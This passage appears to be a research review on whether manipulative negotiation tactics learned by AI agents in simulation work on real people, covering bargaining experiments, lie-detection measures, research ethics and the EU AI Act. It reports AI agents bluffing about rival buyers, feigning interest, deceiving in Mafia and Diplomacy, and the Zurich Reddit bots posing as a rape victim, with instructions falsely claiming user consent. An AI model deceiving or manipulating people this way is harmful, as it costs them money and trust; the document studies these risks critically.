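*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a real model. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants played a game in which two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first could reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection reduced the value of the points to 60% for the first player and 40% for the second.

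If both players cared only about points, the first could open by offering just 16:

- At the third offer, the first player could demand all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- At the second offer, the other player would therefore have to give them 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36) and keep 40, worth 16 after one delay (40 × 0.4).
- An opening offer of 16 is therefore as good for the second player as waiting.

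An agent trained against a purely self-interested program could learn to offer 16 points, which most people would probably consider insulting. Almost nobody offered so little. People opened with an average of 41.7 points against another person and 38.2 against GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 openings with people but only 9 of 130 with GPT-5.4.

People were less generous to the AI but no more likely to reject its unfair offers. When the opening offer gave them less than half, they accepted 85.3% of offers from people and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4. In the last five of ten rounds, they accepted unfair offers more readily from the AI than from people, after adjustment for offer size. They also reported less anger and disappointment with the AI, and less retaliation against unfair offers.

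Another group in Osaka also faced GPT-5.4, but the AI's earnings could determine another participant's pay, so rejecting an unfair offer could cost a real person money. Opening offers stayed almost the same, at 38.3 points, while acceptance of unfair offers rose to 97.6%. Godazgar and colleagues similarly told some players that the AI might be acting for a human. The gap in earnings was £0.148 per round for these players and £0.160 when the AI seemed to act for itself. That difference could easily be chance, although the data do not quite rule out a modest effect.

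The Osaka results come from only 26 people per group, and the simple comparisons treat each person's repeated decisions as if different people had made them. GPT-5.4 also bargained differently from a person, offering exactly 40 points in 128 of its 130 openings, and this may explain some of the differences. Godazgar and colleagues avoided that problem, had a much larger sample, and also found lower offers to AI. The evidence that people make lower offers to AI is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they respond to unfair offers.

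### What to tell participants in a transfer test

A transfer test should tell all participants the same thing about whether their partner is an AI. In the earlier invented example, the trained agent got 48% of the surplus from people and the baseline agent got 45%. Suppose that knowing the partner is an AI reduces any agent's share by 18%. If participants know this about both agents, the shares fall to 39.4% and 36.9%, and the gain from training falls from 3 points to about 2.5. If they know it only about the trained agent, that agent's share is 5.6 points below the baseline's, and training seems to have made the agent worse.

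Equal disclosure is not enough if it changes how well a particular tactic works. People may disregard a guilt trip from a program, as the weaker emotional reactions in Osaka suggest. A claim about an invented rival buyer might lose less of its effect, or become more believable if people assume that software keeps accurate records. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier study of consumer haggling in which people thought an algorithm's offers were better informed than a person's.

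Researchers should tell participants what the agent's real customers would know about it. If the agent will identify itself as an AI when deployed, it should do so in the test. If it may be deployed with or without that disclosure, researchers can randomly assign whether participants are told, both for the version that uses the tactic and for the version that doesn't. This takes far more participants than measuring the tactic's effect under one disclosure condition. If researchers hide that the agent is an AI, they must also debrief participants afterward.

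Participants should also be told whom the agent represents if real customers would know. A negotiation agent usually acts for a person or a company, and people in Osaka were much more willing to accept an unfair offer when another participant could benefit. The simulated partners' instructions should include the same information. Otherwise, models and people could respond differently because they were given different information about the agent.

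Existing studies are also hard to compare because participants differed in whether they knew they were dealing with an AI. The people who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' agents believed they were talking to other people, while Akbulut and colleagues' participants knew they were using an AI chatbot. That difference alone could make a tactic work in one study and fail in the other.

### The missing experiment

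None of these six studies trained a negotiator against simulated partners and then measured its manipulative tactics on people. Akbulut and colleagues measured the effects of a more manipulative model on people, but the manipulation came from a prompt and the tasks did not involve negotiation. O'Neill and colleagues tested deception in negotiations, but only against other models.

The 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues is still the closest to a test of whether manipulative tactics learned in simulation work on people. Its agents had learned to feign interest and also did so when negotiating with people, but the study did not measure how much this improved their results. Their small neural network also produced much weaker writing than today's language models, which could make the same tactic far more convincing.

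## Can people tell when a negotiating agent is deceiving them?

People probably can't tell very well when a negotiating agent is deceiving them. In decades of laboratory research, people have done only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. But few of those studies involved bargaining, and the liars were human, so a test of whether manipulative tactics transfer to people has to measure detection directly. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because if 95% of an agent's messages are honest, a person who believes all of them will be right 95% of the time without detecting any deception. Satisfaction with the deal is also a poor measure, since people can be happy with a deal that cost them money.

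### What to ask participants

| Measure | How to collect it | What it reveals about transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of each message | Participants mark messages they doubt as they negotiate | Which tactics people see through, even if simulated partners accept them |
| Judgement after the deal | Participants say whether the agent deceived them | Whether people noticed anything wrong overall |
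| False beliefs about the agent's limits | Participants estimate the worst price the agent would have accepted | Whether a lie produced the belief it needs in order to work |
| Perceived fairness | Participants rate the deal | Whether people feel they lost out, which may differ from whether they did |
| Willingness to deal again | Participants choose whether to negotiate with the same agent again | Whether the tactic costs the agent later business |

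A negotiator's beliefs about the other side's limit show most directly how a bluff works. Suppose the bicycle seller would accept $100 but says, "I can't go below $150." If buyers who hear this put the seller's limit at $140 on average, while buyers who don't hear it say $115, the lie has raised their estimate by $25. If the lie raises simulated buyers' estimates by the same amount, but only the simulated buyers pay more, then people believe the lie without acting on it, and the seller's gain does not transfer to them.

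Asking participants whether they believe each message can change the negotiation. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports that people seldom judge truthfulness unless prompted, so a "Do you believe this?" button may create the suspicion it is meant to record. To test for this, researchers can randomly assign some participants to mark messages as they go and question the rest only afterwards. If the first group gets better prices, the button has made them more suspicious.

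Researchers who ask people after the deal whether the agent deceived them need a comparison group. Suppose 40% of people who heard about an invented rival buyer say yes, but so do 35% of people who met the same agent without the lie. Most of the 40% would then reflect a general distrust of sellers, or of AI, rather than detection of the lie.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Suspicious people catch more lies but also doubt more honest messages. Signal detection theory separates the two tendencies. A hit is a lie that the person flags, and a false alarm is a truthful message that the person flags. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone tells the two kinds of message apart. Response bias, or the criterion, measures how readily they choose one answer over the other, as *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) explains in a study of how well people recognize AI-written answers. The usual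 formulas are:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is −1.28. Someone who flags lies and truths equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive criterion means the person is reluctant to flag anything.

Suppose a buyer flags 30% of lies and 10% of truthful messages. Their d′ is −0.52 + 1.28, or about 0.76, and their criterion is about 0.90. If 5% of the messages are lies, the buyer judges this share correctly:

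(0.05 × 0.30) + (0.95 × 0.90) = 0.87

A buyer who never suspects anything is right 95% of the time but catches no lies. Accuracy counts believing a lie and doubting an honest remark as equal errors, but they rarely cost the buyer the same amount. If the first costs $40 and the second almost nothing, the buyer with 87% accuracy is better off.

A more suspicious buyer, who flags 65% of lies and 35% of truths, has nearly the same d′ (0.77) but an accuracy of only 65%. If half the messages were lies, this buyer would be more accurate than the other buyer, at 65% against 60%. The communication researcher Timothy Levine points out that accuracy measured with one proportion of lies does not carry over to another. A detection study should therefore report hits and false alarms separately.

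Rare lies also make d′ hard to estimate for one person, because *z* is infinite when someone flags none or all of the messages of one kind. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which replaces each rate with (flags + 0.5) ÷ (messages + 1). When the numbers of lies and truths differ, this correction can make people seem able to detect lies even if they flagged nothing. Someone who sees 2 lies and 38 truths and flags none of them gets a corrected hit rate of 17%, a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, and a d′ of about 1.26. Fitting one statistical model to everybody's answers is safer than averaging such scores.

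### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognizing 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, and their d′ was 0.24. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths, so the studies differed more in how suspicious people were than in how well they told lies from truths.

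These conditions differ from a negotiation in several ways. In about nine out of ten groups, exactly half the statements were lies. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds, and the person judging it was also talking to the speaker in only 33 of 384 groups. A negotiator can ask questions and notice contradictions over many turns. Familiarity may help a little, since people who had already seen or heard a speaker were 56% accurate, compared with 52% for those who had not. People judged transcripts about as well as sound recordings, and better than silent video, so reading rather than listening seems to do little harm to accuracy.

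People can detect deception much better when they have something to check. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports accuracy of around 70% with structured interviews, evidence-based checklists and simple rules such as looking for detail. A transfer test should therefore let participants make the checks real customers could make, such as searching for the bicycle's market price or asking for a photograph of the brakes. Otherwise the test may overstate the danger of lies that customers could check.

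Lies are also much rarer in ordinary negotiation than in the laboratory. Peskov and colleagues (2020) asked people playing the board game Diplomacy to mark the lies they sent and the received messages they suspected were lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 842 of the 17,289 messages in the twelve games, or 4.9%, were lies. Because senders marked their lies at the time, their intentions don't have to be inferred from the transcript, but players may not admit every lie or may disagree about what counts as one.

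Recognizing that a partner is an AI is a separate skill from detecting its deception. A buyer can be certain that a program is selling a bicycle and still believe its false claims about other buyers. In *Beyond pass or fail*, people told GPT-5's answers from human ones with a d′ of 0.77 in one task and 0.27 in another.

### An automated detector that flags almost everything

A detector that reads each message and warns of lies could help people dealing with a manipulative agent. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues first tried this in the board game Diplomacy, using the language model Llama 3.1. They gave it each message, the state of the board and the moves that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, expected the sender to make. The model flagged 41.3% of messages in a large collection of games between people and Cicero.

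For comparison, they cite the 5% lie rate from Peskov and colleagues' games. Those were different games, so the true rate in the larger collection could be higher. But the model did no better on 1,000 of the labelled messages, 80 of which were lies. It caught 55% of the lies and wrongly flagged 412 truthful messages, often because it treated any move Cicero had not predicted as evidence of deceit.

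Their own method tests whether a proposal is too good to be true. It calculates three quantities from Cicero's estimates of how well each player would do under different combinations of moves. To illustrate these with a bicycle sale, suppose a seller offers to hold the bicycle until Friday at $120 if the buyer pays $50 of that now. The bicycle is worth $180 to the buyer, who could otherwise make a deal elsewhere that leaves them $30 better off.

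- **Bait** is what the buyer gains by accepting if the seller keeps the promise. The buyer ends up $60 ahead instead of $30, so the bait is $30.
- **Switch** is what the buyer loses if they accept and the seller cheats. If the seller keeps the deposit and sells to someone else, the buyer is $50 down instead of $60 up, a difference of $110.
- **Edge** is what a cheating seller gains from the buyer's acceptance, which is the $50 deposit.

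A small neural network uses the three numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it. On the same 1,000 messages, it caught only 24% of the lies but raised just one false alarm. The table reports these results and those of Bond and DePaulo in the same measures. The last column assumes that 5% of messages are lies.

| Judge | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
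| Buyer in the example above | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 87% |
| People in Bond and DePaulo | 48% | 39% | 0.24 | 61% |
| Llama detector | 55% | 45% | 0.26 | 55% |
| Bait, switch and edge | 24% | 0.1% | 2.3 | 96% |
| Someone who never suspects | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 95% |

The Llama detector was about as good at telling lies from truths as untrained people in laboratory studies, though they judged different material. The method based on bait, switch and edge was far better, but its d′ depends heavily on a single false alarm, and its accuracy is barely higher than a person would get by believing every message. In the larger collection, this method flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those flags correct.

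The method would need a lot of adapting for price negotiations. It works on promises and requests about specific moves, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed contained no such proposal. A lie about a rival buyer, such as "Someone else is coming for it at five", doesn't contain one either. The method also learned from people's lies, so its success does not show that it would catch a trained agent's lies.

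### Why a detector cannot stand in for people

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used a language model to estimate how many lies people would notice, rather than to warn people about lies. They studied Mafia, a party game in which most players try to identify a secret minority, the mafia, who pretend to be ordinary townspeople. GPT-4o agents played 35 games among themselves. GPT-4-Turbo then read transcripts of those games and of 28 games between people, and guessed which two players in each game were the mafia.

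The detector named at least one of the two correctly in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. This difference is too small to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people do. Random guessing would also have done slightly worse on the model games (37.8% against 40.3%), because they had more players on average. The percentages count each game once for each day of play. On day two, which every game reached, the detector was right in 18 of 35 model games and 16 of 28 human games, so two more correct guesses on the model games would have closed the gap. On day four, the detector did better on the model games, with 7 of 9 correct against 5 of 8 for the human games.

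The transcripts also differed in length, not just in the quality of the deception. The models' messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6, and the models sent nearly four times as many. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not hurt the detector's performance, because it did better when given more days of play. But each extra day also added votes and eliminations, which are useful clues regardless of message length.

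Even a large and clear difference would not have shown whether people can tell when a model is deceiving them, because no person judged the model games. The experiment measured how well GPT-4o avoids detection by GPT-4-Turbo. As with simulated buyers, a model stood in for a person, this time as the suspicious listener. A person might find a 110-word denial suspicious or stop reading it halfway through.

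Models also have their own response biases, which vary from study to study. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock) found that language models judged 67% to 99% of messages to be true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports twelve later studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged people's truthfulness, with a best accuracy of 57.7%. Gemini was too inclined to judge that people were lying, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. The choice of model as judge could therefore determine whether an agent's deception appears undetectable or obvious.

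Newer models may well detect lies better, but that would not make them better substitutes for people, because a substitute has to miss the lies that people miss. If a simulated partner caught every invented deadline, an agent whose invented deadlines fool people would look harmless.

Language models are more useful for labelling deception when they can see the facts. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), a model labelling deceptive acts in game logs agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.71 compared with 0.79). This supports replacing annotators, who read the record afterwards, with a model, but the person being deceived knows much less than an annotator. In the used-car study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the judge saw both sides' true price limits, while the uninformed party had only what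 the other side told them.

### Worse deals that people did not notice

People may also fail to notice that a negotiation went badly for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace, each with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled without consulting the employees. In the marketplace with binding results, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

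Anthropic also ran three other versions of the marketplace for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the average price was about $20. In one case, the same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

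The survey showed almost no sign of this. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed marketplace and by Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had acted for them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

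Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings fit that conclusion, but there are too few rankings to settle it. Of 28 rankings, 17 favored Opus, so the true share of people preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and many may have noticed something. The fairness average could also hide complaints. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and if those parties were the buyer and the seller, complaints from Haiku's buyers and Haiku's sellers would cancel out.

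These negotiations were also between agents, so no employee faced a manipulative tactic directly. Nobody measured whether the stronger agents won by deceiving the weaker ones. Satisfaction surveys would have the same weakness in a transfer test. A person who sells a bicycle for $38 does not see the $65 that a better negotiator would have got, and has little reason to feel cheated. Researchers know both sides' limits, so they can compare each person's fairness rating with their actual share of the surplus.

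### Noticing a tactic is not the same as resisting it

A tactic can work on people who see through it. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* reports a survey of 406 people about manipulative website designs, such as those that push visitors towards a purchase. Most knew that such designs could influence them, but this general awareness did not equip them to resist. According to a summary from IRiSC, the research group that ran the survey, people who recognized specific designs more easily were less likely to be influenced. Spotting a particular trick may therefore help more than knowing that tricks exist. But even a tenant who strongly suspects that the landlord has invented another applicant may pay the asking rent rather than risk losing the flat.

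An unnoticed tactic can also achieve nothing. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had copies of Cicero play one another with different levels of communication. Compared with random messages, the most useful kind of message gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and that difference could have been chance. Being assigned France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres. In a separate set of games, Cicero beat nearly all its human opponents while deceiving and persuading less than they did. Someone who saw only the victories might have attributed them to persuasion or deception.

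Those human games also show how to measure detection and efficacy separately. Players marked the messages they thought were lies, which measures detection. They also entered their planned moves before the conversation, so researchers could measure efficacy by checking whether they switched to what another player had suggested. To measure efficacy in a price negotiation, participants could privately record the most they would pay before and after talking to the agent.

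Some studies combine whether a lie is detected and what the agent gains from it into a single score. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests agents that owe a customer something and have a reason not to provide it. In seven of its eight settings, a lie counts as successful only if the customer fails to detect it and the agent also withholds what it owes. Suppose an agent lies to 100 customers. Forty detect the lie, but the agent still withholds what it owes from 30 of them. It also withholds what it owes from 50 of the 60 who don't detect the lie. The success rate is 50%, although 80 customers didn't get what they were owed.

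Comparing people who noticed a tactic with people who did not doesn't show whether noticing protects them. Suppose buyers who suspected that the rival bidder was invented paid $124 on average, buyers who believed in the bidder paid $132, and buyers who never heard the claim paid $120. The $8 difference between the first two groups may not be due to suspicion, because suspicious people may be harder bargainers who would have paid less anyway. To find out, researchers would have to influence noticing at random, for example by warning a randomly chosen half of the participants that the agent may invent rival buyers. If the warning raises d′ (how well people distinguish lies from true claims) but the lie still adds as much to the price, telling customers about the tactic will not protect them.

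## What may researchers do to people in order to test a manipulative agent?

Warning participants that an agent may lie to them could weaken the effect researchers want to measure. Saying nothing avoids this problem, but then participants have not really agreed to what happens to them. American ethics rules allow some concealment when the risks are small and people know they are in a study, and most tests of bargaining tactics could meet those conditions. Using a manipulative agent on people who don't know they are being studied is much harder to justify, as a University of Zurich team found in 2025.

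### How much concealment the rules allow

Most American rules on research with people go back to the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services provides the full text in *Read the Belmont Report*. Researchers may leave something out of the consent form only if the study truly needs the omission, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. They may never hide a risk to get someone to take part, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully.

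That duty to answer truthfully is awkward when a chatbot talks to participants. If a buyer asks the seller agent, "Is this part of the experiment?", the agent answers on the researchers' behalf. A filter could detect such questions and send a prepared, truthful reply.

The Common Rule, the US regulation for federally funded research, usually requires approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that checks the risks and the consent process. It exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a page from the US Army's medical research command (MRDC), defines these as interventions that are brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and that researchers have no reason to think participants will find offensive or embarrassing. Its examples include playing an online game and dividing a nominal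 sum of cash with someone else, which is close to a bargaining experiment.

This exemption allows deception if participants authorise it. Under the Social Security Administration's version of the rule, they must agree to take part after learning that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research. According to advisory committee guidance published by HHS (2017), the exemption covers restaurant customers who agree to a survey without knowing that it concerns tipping policies, but not students whom a simulated dating app rejects. The students are excluded even if they agreed to have things withheld from them, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated.

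By that standard, inventing a rival buyer for a bicycle would probably qualify. A guilt trip might not, and an agent that insults people to get its way almost certainly would not. An agent that writes its own messages is harder to judge because researchers cannot read the messages in advance. A study that does not qualify can still go ahead if an IRB approves it. The board can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without the waiver.

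Psychologists have their own code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). According to a summary in 1Cademy's *Justifying Deception in Research*, the code permits deception only if the study's likely value outweighs the risks, no honest method is feasible, and the study is not reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Researchers must then explain the deception as soon as possible. The association was still revising the code in August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

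Similar studies get very different levels of scrutiny. Shen and colleagues treated their experiment, in which a chatbot had a hidden motive, as "authorized deception", and an IRB approved it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) obtained consent and debriefed everyone but had no board review, on the grounds that it only collected questionnaires "without any intervention". Under the HHS guidance, however, communicating with a participant can count as an intervention.

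### Does a warning remove the effect?

A warning may cost less than researchers fear. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form said that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. The models persuaded people anyway. Since everyone received the warning, the study cannot show how much it weakened the effect. (The university's ethics committee considered the study exempt, but participants who might have heard false claims had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.)

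The wording of the warning probably affects the result. "The seller may say things that are not true" leaves buyers to work out which things, much as in an ordinary sale, while "The seller may invent a rival buyer" reveals the tactic. For a fair comparison, researchers can give the general warning to everyone, including people who meet the version of the agent without the tactic. The measured effect then applies to buyers who have had such a warning.

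Some researchers tell participants more, but only after the experiment. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants then learned that their partner had been a language model. In the debriefing for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned whether each persuader had been a person or an AI, and received the correct quiz answers that were already known.

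Full disclosure beforehand is easy to defend but changes what a study can measure. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) warned participants about misleading or emotionally manipulative chatbots and let them skip any scenario, though nobody did. Participants read and discussed the scenarios, so the study examined how people view manipulation rather than whether they give in to it. Similarly, participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails, knew that the messages were simulated and never received them in their own inboxes. Someone who spots a suspicious email in a survey may still click on it when busy at work.

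### Lies by the experimenter and lies by the agent

Experimental economists usually forbid deceiving participants, and some of their journals reject studies that do it, mainly because an experiment about incentives works only if people believe what the experimenter tells them about the incentives. Someone who has learned that experimenters lie may not believe the next study's payments are real, even if another laboratory runs it honestly.

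This rule does not stop players from lying to each other. In a bluffing game, the experimenter truthfully explains that players may make false statements. A negotiation agent can also make false statements if the experimenter tells participants that the seller may bluff, but that permission covers only claims within the negotiation.

| What the participant reads | Who is responsible for the lie | Does "the seller may bluff" cover it? |
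|---|---|---|
| The agent writes, "Someone else is coming for it at five." | The agent, as a player in the game | Yes |
| The agent writes, "This chat is about to close and you'll lose your bonus." | The researchers, because the claim is about the study | No |
| The instructions describe the agent as another participant. | The researchers | No |
| The instructions promise a bonus that nobody will pay. | The researchers | No |

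An agent trained to win could easily learn to lie that the chat is closing, because participants have a real reason to fear losing their bonus. Researchers should block the agent from making claims about the study, its payments or its staff. Such claims could also distort the results, since a tactic that depends on the person being in an experiment would not work on a real customer.

Godazgar and colleagues labelled human players as AI but told participants the truth about the payment rule and the consequences of each choice, then explained the deception at the end. Of the 2,227 people who answered a final question, 204 (9.2%) said they had doubted that the "AI" players were really AI. Researchers who rely on a false label should ask this question, because people who doubt the label may weaken its measured effect.

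### The safeguards in a study of 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues measured how far a model could change people's views and choices, and they deceived participants much more than a bargaining test would need to. They told some people that local non-profit organisations were partners in the study, and others that they were testing a new investment or health platform. To stop people from looking up the invented charities, the researchers barred them from leaving the browser window. Participants who invested a bonus believed that a "Historical Market Replay" would determine their return, but no replay took place.

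The study had four main safeguards. An internal ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised it. The charities and products did not exist, so nobody could give real money to a bad cause or take a harmful supplement. The sums were small. Participants got a guaranteed bonus of $3 in the US, £3 in the UK and ₹180 in India for the public policy task, and an extra $1, £1 or ₹180 to keep or invest in the finance task. Everyone completed a debriefing with a video, written text and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

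These safeguards do not all limit harm equally well. An ethics committee inside the company that makes the model has a conflict of interest, which independent chairs reduce but do not remove. Invented products protect people better because a mistaken belief about an imaginary supplement matters little after the study. The policy task concerned real subjects, such as farm subsidies in India, so a changed opinion could affect how someone votes. The quiz can show that people understood the debriefing, but not that their opinions went back to what they were. Researchers could check by asking for the same opinions again after the debriefing and a few weeks later.

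A bargaining test has an advantage here because researchers can repay the money a participant lost, although repayment can't make up for the unpleasantness of a guilt trip. If buyers who heard about an invented rival paid $4 more on average than buyers who did not, researchers could give everyone in the first group an extra $4. This won't contradict the instructions if they describe the bonus as a minimum.

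These safeguards meant that participants had little to lose. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. Someone deciding what to do with $3 may not behave like a tenant who could lose a flat. Higher stakes could make people check claims more carefully or make them more afraid of losing the deal, so it isn't clear whether a low-stakes test overstates or understates a tactic's effect.

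Researchers can raise the stakes somewhat by paying bonuses to only a few participants, chosen at random. Giving one participant in 50 a bonus of up to £150 costs the same on average as giving everyone up to £3. The chance of a larger bonus may make people take the negotiation more seriously, although a 2% chance of £150 is not equivalent to a guaranteed £150.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

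Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided the problem of artificial stakes by not telling anyone about their experiment. They used AI to write 1,783 comments over four months on the Reddit debate forum r/ChangeMyView, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The most successful version tailored its arguments to each person and had a success rate of 18%.

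In April 2025, the moderators told the forum that some accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a separate AI read people's posting histories to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably so that it would not refuse.

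*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. They also said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

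Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen and rejected the idea that it was low-risk. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. The moderators said they had helped with other studies and would have been happy to hear from the researchers beforehand.

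The Washington Post (2025) reported that the university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 as part of a project of four studies on reducing political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, describing the risks as minimal and the insights as important.

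The moderators replied that publishing the results would encourage similar experiments, according to BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, describes the experiment as "halted" after objections, but Reddit's chief lawyer said the company learned of it only after the researchers had run it.

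The argument about feasibility has some merit, since people would probably have responded differently to accounts labelled as AI. But it justifies at most hiding the use of AI. It does not justify having an account pretend to be a rape victim, or failing to ask the moderators. The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, because people may have been swayed by sympathy for an invented victim rather than by the account's argument.

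The equivalent test for a negotiation agent would be to let it haggle with strangers on a website for second-hand goods. That would be worse in one respect, because the strangers could lose money. The forum's members had at least asked people to try to change their minds, though they hadn't asked for invented life stories.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

A developer testing a manipulative agent in Europe also has to consider the EU's AI Act. Article 5 bans the sale or use of AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social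 or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues mention only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which makes the ban look narrower than it is.

For a bargaining agent, much depends on what counts as significant harm. Paying $40 too much for a bicycle probably does not count, but agreeing to an unaffordable rent might. The article also mentions harm to groups, so small losses across many customers might count too.

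Article 2 contains two exceptions for research. The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so an agent that a university builds only for an experiment falls outside it. It also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This second exception probably covers a company that tries an unreleased agent on recruited participants in a made-up sale, but not one that tries it on actual customers. The Act's preamble says that systems not built solely for research, which would include a commercial chatbot, remain subject to the Act even when researchers use them.

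Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act set conditions for testing certain high-risk systems in the real world outside official test programmes. These include an approved plan, informed consent in most cases, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The tests must still comply with the Act's ban on manipulation. An agent that sells bicycles is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that negotiates salaries for an employer might.

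The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Neither change makes it legal to manipulate customers. The exceptions apply only to the AI Act, so data protection and consumer law can still apply to an experiment that the Act exempts.

### Safer alternatives and what they lose

Bluffing games are the easiest alternative to defend. Players of Diplomacy or poker expect to be lied to, so the experimenter need not deceive anyone. The method's weakness is that a shopper, unlike a player, may never consider that the seller is lying about a rival buyer, so a tactic that fails in a game could still work in a shop. A tactic could also work better in a game than in a shop, because people may take more risks when only points are at stake.

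Researchers can study records of agents already in use, such as the sales conversations that Chen compared with simulated ones. These conversations had real stakes, and studying them exposes no one to additional manipulation. But the researcher cannot assign tactics at random, so an agent that used deadlines only with hesitant customers would make deadlines look ineffective. Chen says that this kind of problem "doomed" earlier attempts to draw causal conclusions from such records. The records were useful for Chen's comparison because comparing simulated messages with real ones does not require causal conclusions.

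Using records also raises questions of consent, since customers agreed to talk to a company, not to take part in research. Researchers often give these questions little attention. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of papers that used Reddit data, which is usually less private than sales records. Only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned an ethics board or a similar term.

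Researchers could also test one scripted tactic at a time instead of a fully trained manipulator. An ethics committee can then read the exact sentence that participants will see and judge how much harm it could do, and researchers can tell which tactic caused the result. But a trained agent can choose when and on whom to use each lie, and combine it with other tactics. Researchers who find that a single invented deadline raises prices by $3 still know little about the effect of an agent that saves deadlines for buyers who sound anxious. Scripted tests will often understate the danger, although they can also overstate it if a good agent would rarely use the tactic.

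These methods have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use more than one. If a false deadline raises prices in a consensual experiment, and customers in sales records often pay soon after hearing one, the two results support each other. A trial of the complete agent could then focus on measuring what the timing and combination of tactics add.

### Cost, samples and participants who use AI

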